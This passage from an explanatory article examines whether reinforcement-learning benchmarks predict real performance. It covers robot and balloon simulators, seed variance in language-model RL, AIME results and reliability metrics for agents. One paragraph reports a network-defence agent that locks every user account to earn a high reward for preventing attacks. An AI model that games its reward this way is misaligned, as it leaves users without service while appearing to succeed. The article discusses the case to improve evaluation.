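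The second robot has an extra joint and a different reward, and its episodes continue after a fall. When episodes in the Gym version were also made to continue after a fall, one of the model-based algorithms performed worse but the other barely changed, so this difference alone does not explain the reversal. The change also affected a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which learns varied behaviours without a reward. DIAYN had learned various ways of moving in the original Gym version, but when episodes continued after a fall, it learned to lie in different positions.

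Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton conclude that researchers should test benchmarks as carefully as algorithms. Neither Hopper version is necessarily wrong. But if algorithms rank differently on two simulated hopping robots, a high score on either is weak evidence of how an algorithm would perform on a real walking robot, and even weaker evidence of how it would perform on a power grid.

### Is realism worth the cost?

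Realistic simulators usually need more computing time, which leaves less for repeated training. In the power-grid experiments, each run was limited to 48 hours. Agents with the extra rules completed far fewer training steps because the rules took time to compute, so the algorithms were compared after different amounts of training. A hundred runs on a fast, simple benchmark can establish a small difference between algorithms that five runs on a detailed simulator would miss. That may make the simple benchmark more useful for developing an algorithm, but even precise results are of little use for deciding whether to install a controller if the benchmark tests the wrong task.

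Reproducibility is a weaker objection to realistic simulators, because a simulator can generate complicated weather and still repeat it exactly. Loon's production simulator was proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat its tests, but the Balloon Learning Environment has published sets of 1,000 and 10,000 numbered test conditions, and anyone can run another controller on them.

Recorded data doesn't respond to what the agent does. This hardly matters for balloons, which don't change the wind. But if a simulated car brakes and the recorded car behind it keeps its original speed, the resulting crash may be an artefact of the recording. Simulating the other drivers' responses solves this, but then the result depends on how accurately the simulation models human behaviour.

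A detailed simulator can also contain errors that an agent learns to exploit. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network-defence agent that locks every user account. A badly designed reward may give it a high score for preventing attacks, even though nobody can use the network. Of the 66 cybersecurity papers they reviewed, 17 modelled the task incorrectly and another 6 had minor modelling errors. Extra detail doesn't prevent such mistakes and may make them harder to find. Watching what the agent does and testing it in a second simulator built by someone else would catch at least some of them.

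### Does any benchmark predict performance in use?

The most direct test of a simulator would be for researchers to publish their simulated results first, then run the same controllers on the real system. They should include some controllers that the simulator ranks far apart and some that it ranks close together, and assign them at random to comparable days or sites. A simulator that ranks controllers at random has a 50% chance of putting two in the right order, but only a 1 in 120 chance with five.

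To assess risk, a simulator has to get the frequency of bad outcomes right as well as the order. If it predicts that the balloon will spend less than two hours in range on 5% of days, this should happen on about 5% of real days. Researchers could also build the simulator from earlier years' data and test its predictions on later years, which would show how quickly it goes out of date. The rarest disasters would still be hard to check, though, because of the $3/n$ rule.

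Among the simulators discussed here, Loon's has the best evidence that its results carry over to the real world. The learned controller beat StationSeeker in simulation and then in real flights. But that is only one pair of controllers, and the evidence applies only to Loon's own simulator. Pasetsky and colleagues tested their planner only in the open replacement, so its lead over Perciatelli44 has not been confirmed in flight.

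A ranking from simulation can also reverse on a real machine, as it did when Raffin and colleagues moved SAC and the open-loop gait to a four-legged robot. RL2Grid and the traffic study use more realistic tasks than Atari or Hopper, but neither compares its rankings with results from a working grid or a real street.

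## Do the same problems arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

When a language model answers a mathematics problem, the state is the text so far and an action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The environment only appends that token to the text. At the end, a program checks the answer and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. The same tokens always produce the same text and the same reward, so the environment is deterministic, and a trainer can restart it from any point by copying the text.

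In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. The algorithm then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which 70% of the training steps had no learning signal for this reason.

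The proof that a fixed list of actions is enough also applies to language models. For any one problem, a memorised answer gets the same reward as careful reasoning, so researchers have to test models on new problems, just as they test maze agents on new mazes. The randomness comes from drawing each token from a probability distribution, from the usual differences between training runs, and from the small number of problems in many tests.

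### A test with thirty problems

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for these models, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine small models this test and two others 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling tokens. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points, if a model answers each of the 30 problems independently. In their main results for AIME 2024, the standard deviation is mostly between 3 and 7 points.

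Scores also depend on test settings. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on a different computing cluster shifted them by up to 8. Settings can even reverse which model scores higher. One of Verma's trained models beat its starting model by 16.7 points when it always chose the most likely token, but lost by 23.6 points when both could reason at length before answering.

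### Which published gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with the same setup, using the best settings for each model. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations over ten test seeds for AIME and three for MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
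| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported strong gains, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the models trained by reinforcement learning from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. LIMR and Oat-Zero clearly beat their starting model on MATH500 and AIME 2024, but not on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. AIME 2025 may also have been too hard for these models to show progress, since the starting model solved fewer than one problem in ten.

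The seeds in this study affected only the evaluation, not the training. The results show that DeepScaleR is better than its starting model, but because each model came from one training run, they don't show that repeating its training would produce another model as good. The results also come from small models from early 2025, so they are little evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve now.

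### A hundred training runs for two points

The earlier estimate of about 99 training runs per method to detect a gain of 2 percentage points comes from Verma, whose runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points between training seeds. With that spread, the usual sample-size formula gives 15.7 × (5/2)² ≈ 98.1 runs, which rounds up to 99. Detecting a gain of 3 points takes 44 runs, and detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16.

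The result is only as good as this standard deviation, $\sigma$, and a language-model paper may report several kinds of spread:

| Scores vary across | What the spread shows | Suitable as $\sigma$ here? |
|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | How much repeating the training would change the result | Yes |
| Checkpoints of one run | How much the score fluctuates during training | No |
| Possible samples of test questions | How precisely the test measures one model | No |
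| Prompts within a test | How much results differ from question to question | No, but it helps to give one model's score a margin of error |

*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports a score of 54.2 ± 6.4 for its method on AIME 2024, and correctly labels the 6.4 as coming from four rounds of testing, not from separate training runs.

Several recent experiments found much less variation between training seeds than Verma's 5 points. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models for programming, the standard deviation across three seeds was below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion. In *DAGent* (2026), which trained research agents, the standard deviation stayed below 1.6 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula gives only four runs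 per method to detect a 2-point gain, or about six after accounting for the uncertainty of estimating the standard deviation from so few runs.

Other results are closer to Verma's figure. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents try to improve a small language model, mostly found standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, but one reached 6.9 on programming tests. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked examples. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured from single runs.

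Three runs are too few to establish which figure is typical. The Greek runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, an observed standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value as high as 6.3. Low values in several experiments are stronger evidence than a low value in one, but those experiments may not have repeated the whole training process. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs for a screen-control model differed by at most 0.9 points on each test. All three started from the same previously trained model, and the seed affected only the choice and order of training prompts and the sampling of answers. Repeating the earlier training as well could have produced larger differences.

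Even small differences between seeds can reverse a close comparison. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, over three seeds. With the seed used in the main experiment, Cue-GRPO solved 1.0 percentage point more of the problems on the first attempt, but with the other two seeds it solved 0.1 and 0.5 points fewer. Its advantage in problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was more consistent, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 points across the three seeds.

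### Agents with tools, websites and users

Besides appending tokens, a model that acts as an agent might run a program, click a button on a website or talk to a customer. In tests, a second language model often plays the customer. The same action can have different results, because a page may load slowly or the simulated customer may phrase a request differently each time. Restarting is also harder, because the tester has to restore every file and database the agent changed.

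Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran 12 combinations of model, settings and agent software ten times each, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If one run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is fairly typical of their results, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about ±4.2 points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck.

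Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, did not remove the variation. Rounding differences on the GPU can change which token ranks as most likely, and the environment can respond differently. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies, much like the cascading effect in training. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one attempt at a business task scored 19 of 28 points and another scored none.

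Researchers can also add disturbances deliberately, as they do in games. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Most of the 15 models still performed well with the faults and format changes, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. A benchmark with unreliable tools but fixed wording would not have revealed this weakness.

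### Succeeding every time

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task, its chance of completing it eight times in a row is only 0.9⁸, or 43%, assuming independent attempts. An average score doesn't reveal whether an agent has this problem. Compare two agents with the same average:

| | Agent A: 90% chance on every task | Agent B: always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
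| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts | 43% | 90% |

Agent A suits a programmer who can check each attempt and try again. Agent B is better for unattended work, as long as someone knows which tasks not to give it. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed pass^k.

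To estimate pass^k for a task from $c$ successes in $N$ attempts, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts and $k = 5$, this gives 126/252, or 50%. Simply raising the observed 90% to the fifth power gives 59%, and that shortcut is too high on average. The estimate has to be made for each task before averaging. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and in all eight attempts on 25% of retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%.

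In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding model had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of problems in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks do not replace testing on more tasks. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error for performance on new tasks was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a misleading standard error of 2.5 points.

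Milletarì and Kundu also compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Average success rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, and the chance of succeeding every time also rose. But the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. DeepScaleR shows a similar pattern on AIME 2024, where it gained 9.0 points with one attempt and 0.2 points with ten. In these cases, reinforcement learning mainly made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. But each comparison involves only one trained model.

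It is less clear whether newer models are more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as the average of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. Consistency was low for all 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. A model that always fails a hard task gets the maximum score of 1 for it, so its score falls if it starts to solve the task occasionally. With only five attempts, even a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

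A stronger model was much more consistent by a different measure. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, made three attempts to diagnose each fault in a set of computer systems. The share of cases solved in some attempts but not all was 32–36% with Luna and 7–8% with Sol, while the share solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol. One agent using Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical tests, so a comparison based on one test could have ranked it above or below a rival by luck.

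### When nobody can afford a second run

Developers of large models often cannot repeat a training run that takes thousands of GPUs. They can instead measure how much results vary between repeated runs of a smaller or shorter version, and use that spread to judge the expensive run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) trained one recipe three times and found a margin of about ±0.02 in the final performance predicted from each learning curve. If two single runs differ by less than that, the result is best treated as a tie. Applying the margin to an expensive run assumes that it varies about as much as the cheaper ones. Three runs also have a 73% chance of missing a collapse that affects one run in ten.

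Another option is to compare groups of different runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not run the 11 to 40 seeds per method that they needed, but they had trained 15 variants of their model. When they grouped the variants by one choice in the training recipe, the groups' accuracy differed by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008 in a permutation test). They counted each variant as a separate training run, even though they had not repeated every variant.

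A control run helps identify the cause of a change. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos added reinforcement learning, the share of answers that ignored the required format fell from 24% to 2.5%. The drop alone would be weak evidence that the rewards had an effect, because this share had ranged from 3% to 41% across their three supervised seeds. But the share stayed flat in a control run with random rewards, which makes the real rewards a much more likely cause.

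A single training run is enough for someone who only wants to use the finished model, as long as they test it and any model they compare it with in the same way and on enough questions. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500.

A single training run can also show that a result is possible, but not that it is impossible. An early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) drew a conclusion from one trained model that never made a certain click in 14 tests. Repeating the training with five seeds gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

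Single runs are least useful for ranking two similar training methods. If the methods are equally good and the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, comparing one run of each will show a gap of more than 2 points 78% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a gap that large will still appear 16% of the time.
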